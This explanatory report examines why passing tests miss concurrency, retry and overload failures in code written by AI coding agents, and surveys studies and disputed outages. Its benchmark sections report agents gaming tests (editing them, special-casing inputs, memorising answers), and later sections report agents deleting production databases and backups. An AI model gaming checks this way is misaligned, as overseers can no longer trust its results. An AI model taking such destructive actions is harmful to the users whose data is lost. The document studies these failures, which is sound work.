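# Evaluating agent-written code for emergent system-level failures

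## The failures in question and the terms needed to discuss them

A system-level failure is a software failure that arises from the combination of components, load and timing, and that doesn't appear when any component runs alone under easy conditions. An online shop may work for a hundred customers but stop for everyone at ten thousand, or run well for months and then fail when two orders arrive within the same few milliseconds. Engineers have studied such failures for decades, but finding them has become more urgent because AI systems now write a large share of new code, and teams often accept that code because it passes tests run under easy conditions.

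### How a coding agent's change reaches users

A coding agent is an AI system that edits a codebase, runs commands and tests, and revises its work with little human help. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to one such agent, describes a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying results. When a user types "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the test suite, read the error output, find, read and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. The tests prompt the work and are also the agent's main evidence that the work is done. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a user asks for a like button, and the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and "hands back something it believes works".

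An agent-written change is a codebase modification whose code came mostly from a coding agent. GitHub, the largest host of source code, has its own agent, Copilot, which can work in the background. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, Copilot edits the code on a branch, a separate line of development, and can then open a pull request, a proposal to add the branch to the shared code. Automated tests run on the proposal, and a reviewer reads it. If the tests pass and the reviewer approves, someone merges the change. Deployment then puts the merged code into production, the machines that serve real users.

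GitHub builds some human checks into this path. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who assigned Copilot the task does not count, so someone else must approve the change. Automated workflows also wait, by default, until a person allows them to run. But no step exposes the change to production traffic before deployment unless a team adds one.

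### The parts of a running system

A process is a running program with its own memory. It can contain several threads, which carry out instructions at the same time and share the process's memory, so one thread can change a value while another is using it. A service is a program that does one job, such as taking payments, for other programs that send it requests over a network. A large application may consist of many services on many machines. Rutgers University's *What Is a Distributed System?* points out that programs on different machines cannot read each other's memory or rely on a common clock, and can coordinate only by sending messages.

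Programmers use a few devices to keep all this in order. A lock lets one thread at a time use a piece of data while the others wait. A queue holds work until something is free to do it. A cache stores a copy of data so that a program need not fetch or compute it again. A timeout limits how long a caller waits for a reply, and a retry is another attempt after an error or a timeout.

A unit test checks one small piece of code in isolation, often with stand-ins for the components it depends on. Graves writes in *Larger Testing* that a "small" test at Google may use only one thread, one process and one machine. An integration test joins several components and checks that they work together. Both are usually synthetic tests, which use scripted or generated inputs and traffic instead of real use. Google's *Testing for Reliability* contrasts traditional tests, which check software offline during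 development, with production tests, which check a live service.

### What "emergent" means

Engineers often call system-level failures emergent. *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* uses the word for behavior that is hard to predict from the behavior of the components. Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, suspects that there is "more glitter than substance" in the term and that most such failures are probably just unexpected. Rushby's example is traffic jams, which look emergent until the model of each car includes the fact that, in heavy traffic, fast cars cannot overtake slow ones and have to brake. The jams then follow from the model.

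In the modest sense, which is the useful one for testing, an emergent failure is just one that depends on a combination of conditions. A tester who can create that combination therefore has a good chance of seeing the failure before customers do.

### Four classes of failure

Ordering failures depend on the interleaving, the order in which the steps of concurrent operations take place. Suppose that deposits of 20 and 30 both read a bank balance of 100 before either writes a new one. The later write erases the effect of the earlier one, so the account ends at 120 or 130 instead of 150, an error called a lost update. Another ordering failure is a deadlock, in which two threads each hold a lock that the other needs, and both wait forever. Ordering failures are the most straightforward kind of interaction failure, a system-level failure that comes from the way threads, processes or services affect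 one another. They occur even in mature systems, and one set off the October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider.

Overload failures are load-dependent, meaning they appear only above some rate of traffic or under some pattern of it. Under contention, hundreds of requests wait for the same lock or database row. In a retry storm, callers of a slow service time out and try again, and the extra requests slow the service further.

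Retries cause this problem because they make sense for any single call. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* calculates that if a call succeeds 99% of the time, allowing one retry raises the success rate to 99.99%, since both attempts fail only 0.01 × 0.01 of the time. This calculation assumes that the two attempts fail independently. In an overloaded service they don't, because whatever caused the first failure is still there for the second attempt. Layers make the problem worse. If three layers of services each make up to three attempts, one customer's request can become 27 requests to the service beneath them.

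A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its trigger has gone, because the system's own reactions, such as retries, sustain it. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, says that most systems whose clients time out and retry can fail this way, and that reducing the load slightly will not restore them. It also complains that "retry N times on timeout" is still common advice. It counts metastable failures among the most important contributors to downtime in cloud systems, while *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by Amazon researchers, calls them rare. Both can be right, since a single failure that does not end by itself can do a lot of damage.

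Partial failure means that one component is slow or down while the rest keep running. A product page may hang because the service that recommends other products is slow, although everything else on the page is ready. Or a service may do what a caller asked but its reply may get lost, so the caller cannot tell whether the request succeeded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a similar problem in the software that runs coding agents. A worker process completes an action in an outside system and crashes before recording it, and its replacement finds no record and tries again. Whether the second try does harm depends on whether the outside system recognizes the request as a repeat.

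Error-handling code rarely runs, and programmers often get it wrong. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study in which Yuan and colleagues traced 92% of the catastrophic failures in the distributed systems they examined to incorrect handling of non-fatal errors.

Failures of composition occur when components that each follow a reasonable policy interfere with one another. For example, a health checker removes slow servers from use, and a load balancer sends their traffic to the remaining servers, which then slow down and are removed too. *Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2005) studies a milder case, in which independent programs act on out-of-date status information and use of a shared resource swings inefficiently up and down. The paper describes the problem as "the collective effect of locally reasonable decisions".

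Rushby shows how this can happen even after careful verification. Engineers prove that components A and B together have property P, and that A and C together have property Q. When all three run together, something that C does, perhaps a failure of its own, disturbs the exchange between A and B, and P no longer holds, although every component still behaves correctly by its own specification. Rushby also describes failures in which the system violates a property that nobody had thought to require, so nobody wrote the check that would have exposed them.

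The classes overlap in practice. A lost reply is a partial failure, but the retries that follow can overload the system. The overload can then lengthen the gap between two steps enough to make a rare interleaving common.

### An invented example: reserving stock

Imagine an online shop that sometimes sells goods it does not have. The shop is invented, though its code is of an ordinary kind. A developer asks a coding agent to reserve stock at checkout, and the agent adds these steps:

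1. Read how many units of the item are in stock.
2. Check that at least one is left, and refuse the order if not.
3. Write the stock back as the number read minus one.
4. Ask the payment service to charge the customer. If no reply arrives before the timeout, ask again, up to three attempts in all.

The agent also writes tests for an item in stock, a sold-out item, and a payment that fails once and then goes through. Every test passes, including the shop's older ones. The diff, the list of changed lines that a reviewer sees, is short and easy to follow. Jarmak begins with a similar scene of passing tests and a compact diff, and says that the record may not show whether the tests exercised the behavior that matters.

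The stock-reservation change has three defects. It can lose an update to the stock count, charge a customer twice when the payment service's reply is lost, and multiply the load on an already overloaded payment service through retries.

### Old failures, more code

Programmers have written those four steps by hand many times, so none of this is peculiar to AI. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues) draws its cases from public incident reports that large and small organizations published before coding agents were in use. In *Software is breaking down at a systemic level*, an opinion piece from the weekend of the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026, the programmer Breck-McKye (2026) calls AI both a cause and a symptom of the trouble. Breck-McKye argues that developers lost track of the details years earlier, when they began to build on rented cloud infrastructure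 and other people's free libraries.

The new factors are the volume of code and how few people have read it. In September 2026, GitHub counted 110 million pull requests that began with an agent's draft, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. The count includes drafts that people later reworked, so it does not measure how much agent-written code reached production.

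The evidence on reading is messier. The most detailed comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a single software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Reverts, changes that undo earlier ones, did not become more common, though the paper warns that revert counts miss incidents.

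Data from public repositories are less alarming. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests, but much of that is due to which projects use agents. In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, 71% of the agent ones and 65% of the human ones got a review, and the paper's counts imply that a person took part in the review of about 30% of each group. However, a quarter of the human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of those on human pull requests.

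Human review of agent-written code may even be increasing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human authors. But in 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had invoked the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), an analysis of repositories from AI developers, is similarly ambiguous. It found that review rates were typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI pull requests than for others, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor,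 which suggests that a few prolific accounts produced it.

A recorded approval is weak evidence that anyone read the code. At the startup in *Who Approved This?* (2026), agents acted through people's own accounts, so a person's name on an approval did not establish that they had looked at the code. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a seller of AI code review, 47% said that their organizations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Someone judging the stock-reservation change therefore cannot assume, from an approval and a passing test run, that anyone has considered what happens when two customers want the last unit.

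## Why a passing test suite does not rule these failures out

The agent's tests for the stock-reservation change run all four of its steps, so the faulty lines execute on every test run. Those lines cause failures when another reservation overlaps, when the payment service's reply is lost after the charge, or when that service is already overloaded. The tests create none of these conditions, so they pass.

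### The number of possible orders

Two concurrent threads can interleave their steps in many ways. If each has 10 steps, there are 20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756 possible orders, one for each way of choosing which 10 of the 20 positions belong to the first thread. A third thread of 10 steps raises the number to about 5.6 trillion. The raw count overstates the difficulty, because most steps don't touch shared state and many orders therefore lead to the same result. But each run of an ordinary test covers only one order, and on a quiet test machine, later runs tend to repeat it.

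In the stock example, only the read and the write in each reservation matter, so the steps of two reservations can run in six orders. In two of these, one reservation finishes before the other starts, and the final count is right. In the other four, both reservations read before either writes, so one update is lost.

The six orders are not equally likely, so four failing orders do not imply a two-thirds chance of failure. A test that makes one reservation at a time can produce only the two safe orders.

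### How traffic exposes the defect

Suppose that 5 milliseconds pass between the read and the write, and that requests for the item arrive at random at an average rate of r per second. The number that arrive during the gap then follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.005r. The chance that at least one arrives is

1 − e^(−0.005r)

This is 0.5% at one request per second, 5% at 10 per second and 39% at 100 per second. It is zero in a test that waits for each reply before sending the next request, no matter how many times the test runs.

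Even a 0.5% chance of an overlap is high for a shop, because at one request per second it means about 430 overlaps a day. Load can also lengthen the gap. If a busy database stretches it to 50 milliseconds, the chance of an overlap at 100 requests per second exceeds 99%. Shoppers also don't arrive evenly through the day, so a calculation from the average rate understates the risk during a sale.

### What a run of passes proves

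Repeating a test helps if each run has some chance of triggering the failure. If that chance is p, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

A thousand clean runs put the failure rate below 0.3%, but a shop with 100,000 daily orders could still have almost 300 failures a day. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million clean runs.

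The bound also applies only to the conditions of the runs. A million reservations made one at a time without a failure are good evidence that sequential reservations work, but they provide no evidence about overlapping ones. Repeated runs are also not independent if the test does exactly the same thing each time, so a thousand repetitions of such a test provide little more evidence than one.

By the same arithmetic, the defect is easy to trigger once a test allows requests to overlap. At one randomly timed request per second, about 600 requests, or ten minutes of traffic, give a 95% chance of at least one overlap. To detect the defect, the test also has to check the stock count afterwards.

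### Stand-ins that behave too well

The agent tests a failing payment with a mock, a stand-in for the payment service that returns an error on the first call and success on the second. In the test, an error means that no money moved, but with the real service, the charge may have gone through and only the reply been lost.

The stand-in also answers at once and has unlimited capacity, so three attempts do no more damage than one. A database stand-in that keeps the stock count in memory and answers in microseconds can hide the lost update, because it leaves almost no time between the read and the write.

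Agents seem to use mocks, which are stand-ins for real components, more than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits made in 2025 across 2,168 repositories. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of agent commits added mocks, compared with 26% of non-agent commits. Agents also touched tests more often, in 23% of their commits compared with 13% for non-agents. The study identified mocks by words such as "mock" and "stub", so it measured how often they were used, not whether they were appropriate. A mock is often the sensible choice for a payment service, because testing with the real one could charge a card on every run. But as Hora and Robbes point out, a test with mocks gives assurance only if the mocks match the real components, and a mock can become inaccurate as the real code changes.

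### What the tests check

A test's oracle is the means of judging whether the code behaved correctly. Most unit tests use a simple one that compares a returned value with an expected value. When two customers reserve the last unit at the same moment, both calls return "reserved", and each result would be correct if the other call had not happened. So even a test that overlaps the two calls will pass if it checks only their return values.

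The overlap breaks an invariant, a statement that must hold in every state the system can reach. The one broken here is that units sold plus units in stock equal the shop's starting stock. Another invariant is that no order has more than one charge. Checking these requires repeatedly adding up records across many requests, because a later correction to the stock count can hide an earlier error.

By more conventional measures, agents write decent tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai et al., 2026) compared 179,732 test files written by agents with 24,941 written by people. It classed 85.37% of the agents' checks as strong, meaning roughly that they tested for something specific rather than just that a result existed, against 88.1% of the human ones. The agents' tests also had a greater variety of edge cases, scoring 0.62 against 0.32. However, the edge cases it counted were inputs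 such as zero, minus one, a null value or an empty list, so the score would not reflect tests for a slow reply or a second customer.

A test that does overlap requests may pass on one run and fail on the next. Developers call such tests flaky and often rerun or delete them, and builders of coding benchmarks filter them out, even though an occasional failure may be the only sign of a real defect.

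### One author for the code and the tests

An agent that misunderstands a task can carry the same misunderstanding into its code and its tests, so the tests pass even though the code is wrong. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five language models write solutions to short programming tasks and kept the faulty solutions whose errors were not too obvious. The models then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as their faulty code or in a new one with only the task description. A test counted as finding the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

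The models found about 14% of the faults in the first arrangement and 25% in the second. Asking them to reason step by step didn't help. Test coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, does not explain the difference between the arrangements, since it averaged between 95% and 99% in both for every model. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise found that, when models write tests from buggy code, coverage correlates only weakly with finding the bug.

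Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found the same effect in 318 methods with real bugs from open-source Java projects. One method was meant to treat two pieces of text as equal if they had the same characters, even if they were stored in different kinds of object. The buggy version returned "false" for such a pair, and a model that saw this version wrote a test requiring "false". On average, 3.84% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code required the buggy behavior, against 0.46% of those written from the repaired code. The share that exposed the bug was 2.98% with the buggy code and 8.51% with the repaired code.

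Nobody has the repaired code in advance, so as a substitute, Zhao and colleagues had a model describe what the method was supposed to do and then write tests from that description alone. The average number of methods for which at least one test exposed the bug rose from 45 to 73. When the model was given the code along with the description, the average was only 52.

Independence helps, but it leaves most faults undetected. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), model-written test suites caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even when the models received a specification and inputs that triggered the faults. The first two experiments used small models or models from 2025, so current agents may well do better. They also covered mistakes in individual functions or methods, not failures caused by overlapping requests.

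Starting fresh from the task description might not help much with the stock-reservation change, because "reserve stock at checkout" doesn't mention two customers ordering at the same time. Someone has to add the requirement that the shop never sells more units than it has, however many people order at once.

### Code selected for passing

A coding agent revises its work until the tests pass, so passing is weaker evidence that the code works than it would be if the agent had never seen the tests. Exam scores are similarly less informative when students have practiced on the exam paper.

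In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tested how misleading a passing test suite can be. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. The tests that the agents could see checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined features in ways the written specification already required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, and a hidden test would do both in a single query.

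Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. The gap tended to grow with program size. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, though.

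*SpecBench* treats the whole gap as "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure is for. Some of the gap clearly was reward hacking, as when one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the tests. But an agent can also make an honest attempt and fail to get the features to work together. In both cases, tests of separate parts overstate how well the whole works, which is a problem for anyone judging the change.

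*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolates deliberate exploitation more cleanly. It uses existing coding tasks whose tests were altered to contradict the specification, and the agents were told to follow the specification. An agent could then pass only by doing something it should not. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a corresponding set of short programming puzzles. Agents edited the tests, wrote special cases for the test inputs, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

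These rates depended heavily on the setup. On a second set of project tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could stop and ask for human help. Hiding the tests brought exploitation close to zero, but the agents then did worse on the normal versions of the tasks. The models are from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents.

The agent in the stock example doesn't need to exploit anything. Its tests are consistent with its task, and it stops because they pass.

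### Can a model find the fault itself?

An agent could make up for weak tests by looking for an input that breaks its finished code. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 173 faulty programs that language models wrote for 76 difficult programming problems. Each program passes between 10% and 90% of its problem's official tests and comes with a correct human solution for comparison.

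To succeed, a model must write a test with a valid input and the correct output for it, which the correct program passes and the faulty one fails. When the models were told that the program contained a bug, 86.4% of their inputs were valid, but only 61.3% of their tests exposed the fault. When they first had to decide whether there was a bug, they both recognized and exposed the fault in 49.9% of cases.

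Models struggled most to find an input that exposed the fault. Their success rate fell by about 23 percentage points when a valid input also had to make the two programs behave differently, and by about 8 when they had to predict the correct output for a valid input. Bad tests could also make repair less successful. Models repaired 47.6% of the faulty programs when they had no test to work from, and 41.6% when they first wrote their own.

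Individual models varied widely around these averages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 exposed 79.8% of the faults when told that the code had one and 75.1% when it had to judge for itself, while the weakest model managed 26.0% and 15.6%. *VIBEPASS* also uses problems that earlier models had mostly failed to solve, so the bugs may be harder than average. But each of these faults appears whenever the program receives the right input, whereas exposing the lost update in the stock-reservation code would require a model to propose two requests and the order of their steps, which *VIBEPASS* doesn't test.

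### The case for simple tests

The study that traced 92% of catastrophic failures to mishandled errors suggests that testing can prevent more failures than the evidence so far implies. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system.

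Simple testing of the error-handling code could have detected the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35%, the mistake was trivial. The code ignored the error or merely logged it, shut down the whole cluster in response to too broad a class of errors, or had a comment marking it as unfinished. Unfinished code of this kind in MapReduce left jobs hanging on a 4,000-machine cluster after a rare restart. In another 23%, the error-handling code was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the fault.

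The right sequence of events would always reproduce 74% of the 198 failures, and 98% needed no more than three machines to reproduce. Yuan and colleagues concluded that a unit test could reproduce 77%.

This last figure needs some care because the paper's "unit tests" can be quite large. The example it prints starts three processes as a miniature cluster and makes one of them recover data while another is still accepting writes, which many people would call an integration test. Reproducing a known failure is also much easier than finding an unknown one, because a developer who has read the incident report knows which events to try. In 77% of cases the failure needed at least two events, and in 88% of those the events had to come in a particular order.

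The sample also has few failures that depend on load or thread timing. Only 12 of the 198 involved severe loss of performance, and an overload caused by one company's traffic and retry settings would probably never be reported in a database's bug tracker. Of the 51 failures that did not recur reliably, 27 depended on when an outside event arrived, which a tester can often control. Another 20 came from threads interfering with one another, and reproducing some of these required inserting delays into the code.

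The 58% figure is more robust because a developer can aim to run every error handler in tests without knowing which failure to expect. Agents' changes often miss this goal. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) studied 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents and found test changes in 49.6% of those that altered the code under test. When they ran the test suites for a subset of merged pull requests, the tests left 81.0% of new error-handling lines unexecuted in Python and 86.0% in Java.

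The Java figure rests on only 43 lines. In Python, error handling was especially poorly tested, but much ordinary code went untested too, including 63.1% of assignments. Dipongkor and colleagues did not measure human pull requests, and people may be no better, since the 2014 failures came from code that people wrote.

### What better unit tests could catch

An ordinary unit test could have exposed the double charge in the stock-reservation change if the agent had chosen a better stand-in, one that records the charge, withholds the reply and lets the test count the charges at the end. Requiring full coverage of error handling would not have been enough, because the agent did test its retry code but did not simulate a charge that succeeds without a reply.

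A unit test can also expose the lost update, but it has to pause one reservation between the read and the write, let a second reservation run, and then compare the stock count with the number of units sold. Whoever writes the test must already suspect that a second reservation could run in that gap. For a larger change, where operations can run in thousands of possible orders, unit testing provides no method for finding the dangerous one.

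Unit tests cannot detect the retry problem because they test one piece of code in isolation. They can confirm that the code makes up to three attempts, but whether those attempts will overwhelm the payment service depends on the service's capacity, the rate of orders and the behavior of every other caller.

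## How often agent-written changes cause production failures

Nobody has a good estimate of how often agent-written changes cause production failures. Even critics cannot name a major outage whose published cause is AI-written code, and studies that count smaller failures disagree about whether agents' changes fail more often than people's.

### Amazon's disputed incidents

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. One of them shut shoppers out of checkout, account pages and prices for six hours. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the newspaper had seen two versions of an internal document for a meeting about the outages. The first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, and someone deleted that line before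 the meeting.

Amazon published a correction saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the mistake spread further than Amazon's systems should have allowed. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Roytburg relates that CNBC had obtained a note in which the executive Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop.

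The two accounts conflict less than their headlines. An engineer's change based on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted but not AI-written. Amazon's statement also covers one week of outages, while the deleted line described a pattern over several months. The correction therefore leaves open whether AI-written code played a part in the earlier incidents.

An earlier dispute concerns Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, and AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. AI Incident Database's *Kiro* lists an interruption of about 13 hours in one mainland China region in mid-December 2025. Press reports said Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

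Amazon blames user error, in this case a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions). It says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that no customer asked about the interruption. It says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access. It also calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident entirely false.

CRN reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, so Amazon does not deny that they were involved. The disagreement is over whether to blame the agent for its decision or the people whose settings allowed it. Neither account involves faulty code. The AWS commentator Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, thinks the two corrections, three weeks apart, show that Amazon has moved from "informing" to "coping". That may be a fair reading of Amazon's tone, but it isn't evidence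 about the causes.

### Faulty code and excessive access

The clearest cases of agents doing damage in production also involve access. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) reports that an agent from Replit, a software-building platform, deleted data from a user's application database in 2025. Replit had not properly separated development data from production data, so a development tool could reach live records. Replit restored the data and now separates the two by default. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that in April 2026 another agent deleted a startup's production database and all its volume backups in a single nine-second call.

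Tighter permissions would have prevented these deletions, but better tests of the agents' code would not have. In the stock-reservation example, by contrast, the agent never touches production. People deploy its code in the normal way, and the code fails later under adverse conditions.

Public examples of that second kind are very hard to find. Woodruff argues that teams ship AI-written code faster than they can read it, but concedes that critics cannot point to a single outage that this code caused.

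This is less reassuring than it sounds, because only large outages attract public reports. In Hall's more typical example, an agent adds a retry to a payment call without an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment service recognize a repeated request. The stock-reservation change has the same defect. A shop that charged a few customers twice would refund them and fix the code without reporting the error publicly.

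### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, Microsoft 365 went down for most of a day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights across the United States, and several large banks, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages. Many people suspected AI-written code, but officials and executives soon began to support a different explanation. In this account, organizations were rushing out patches because AI models had found so many security flaws, and some of the patches broke things.

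Three unnamed sources told The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed US outages on rushed fixes when speaking to members of Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. The number of patches had certainly grown. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

People then began to blame the patches publicly. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the failures. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. On November 24, its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed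 the recent banking glitches to real-time AI security patching, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). Moynihan's statement is the best evidence for the theory because he is a named executive in a position to know, although hurried security work also reflects better on the bank than neglect would.

The theory fits the other outages less well. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026), a fact-check published six days before Moynihan's remarks appeared, rated the story misleading because explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it. Officials eventually blamed the flight stoppage on newly installed fiber-optic cable. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a fix from July and said AI agents were not involved. Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*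 (2026) reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, blamed "new technology" running on very old computer systems.

In *Why is Everything Breaking?*, Hanna and Muldowney put more weight on technical debt (the accumulated shortcuts and missing documentation in old systems) and on companies no longer having enough people who understand those systems. They also doubt that a private company would ever admit that AI-written code had caused an outage, because doing so would undermine its case for investing in AI and cutting staff. That motive is plausible, but a company would also be silent if its AI-written code had caused no outage, so silence doesn't show whether one occurred.

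The patch theory is also compatible with the suspicion of AI-written code. The officials and executives blame the number of patches and the rush to install them, which could be true whether people or agents wrote the patches that failed. Testing suffered either way. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff "don't always have time to fully test every update".

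### Counting reverts and follow-up fixes

Studies of ordinary changes do not rely on famous outages. He et al. followed 802 developers at one company and compared each developer's work before and after adopting AI tools. To account for company-wide trends, they used developers whose AI use did not change in the same months as a comparison group. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of a developer's pull requests that were reverts did not rise with AI adoption. AI-labeled pull requests were also no more likely to be followed within two weeks by a bug fix than by a new feature from the same author.

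Even if the share of changes that fail stays the same, a team that doubles its changes will have twice as many failures. For the level of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that developers made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole, but the researchers could not tell whether these repaired old defects or new ones.

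The company also set no limits on AI tool budgets, which made it an unusually favorable place to use AI. Adopting AI increased output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The results are therefore least informative about old systems with many undocumented dependencies, where a seemingly harmless change may be most dangerous.

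In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) compared merged pull requests from agents and people in open-source projects. They looked for bug fixes that touched the same files within 30 days of the merge, then used a language model to classify whether each fix repaired the earlier change. They checked the model's classifications against human judgments. Of 2,012 agent pull requests, 3.68% were followed by such a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

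That interval is wide because the comparison includes only 74 agent pull requests and 95 human ones that needed fixing. The changes date from the first half of 2025, so the agents were much weaker than today's. The same agent that made the change made about 70% of the fixes. When a fix takes only another prompt, developers may repair small faults they would otherwise leave alone, which would raise the agents' count even if their code were no worse than human code.

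Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, used the same public dataset and found no such disadvantage. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests from popular Python projects with 2,275 human ones, looking for commits that introduced bugs. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

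The two studies used different measures and sets of projects, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Agents in the Python study also worked mostly on repetitive, well-structured tasks, which are probably less risky whoever does them.

The two studies give little idea of how often agents' changes cause system-level failures, because neither was designed to sort bugs by type. A fix for a misspelled label can count as much as a fix for a lost update. The evidence on error handling is indirect. Dipongkor and colleagues found little testing of error handling in agents' pull requests, which shows where faults could go unnoticed but not how many there are. Comparable figures for concurrency and performance are even scarcer, and the most direct claim about concurrency comes from a company that sells monitoring.

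### Surveys and vendors' figures

Google's DORA research program relies largely on surveys to study how software teams deliver their work. According to Woodruff's summary of its 2025 findings, teams that used more AI had higher throughput but lower delivery stability, meaning more of their releases went wrong and needed repair. This correlation may not be causal, because pressure to ship quickly could lead a team both to adopt AI and to release more broken software.

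Several companies report larger effects, but they all sell products that benefit from such findings. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, examined about 22,000 developers and found that production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% on teams with high AI adoption. This is hard to reconcile with the flat revert rate that He and colleagues found, although an incident does not always lead to a revert. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, examined 470 pull requests and found an average of 10.83 issues in each AI-generated one and 6.45 in each human one. These counts are limited evidence about production failures, because an issue raised in review may never cause a failure and a reviewer may miss defects like the three in the stock-reservation change.

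In a study by the monitoring company New Relic, engineering leaders rated AI-generated code above human code at review, but the AI code caused nearly twice as many critical problems in production. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* lists edge cases, concurrency and complex state changes among the weak spots, and the claim about concurrency comes from New Relic. This would fit the argument that code can look good and pass its tests but still be fragile under load.

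But the article gives no sample size, and it compares AI-generated code, which most teams say they often ship without checking line by line, with human code that had been peer reviewed. The review could account for some or all of the difference.

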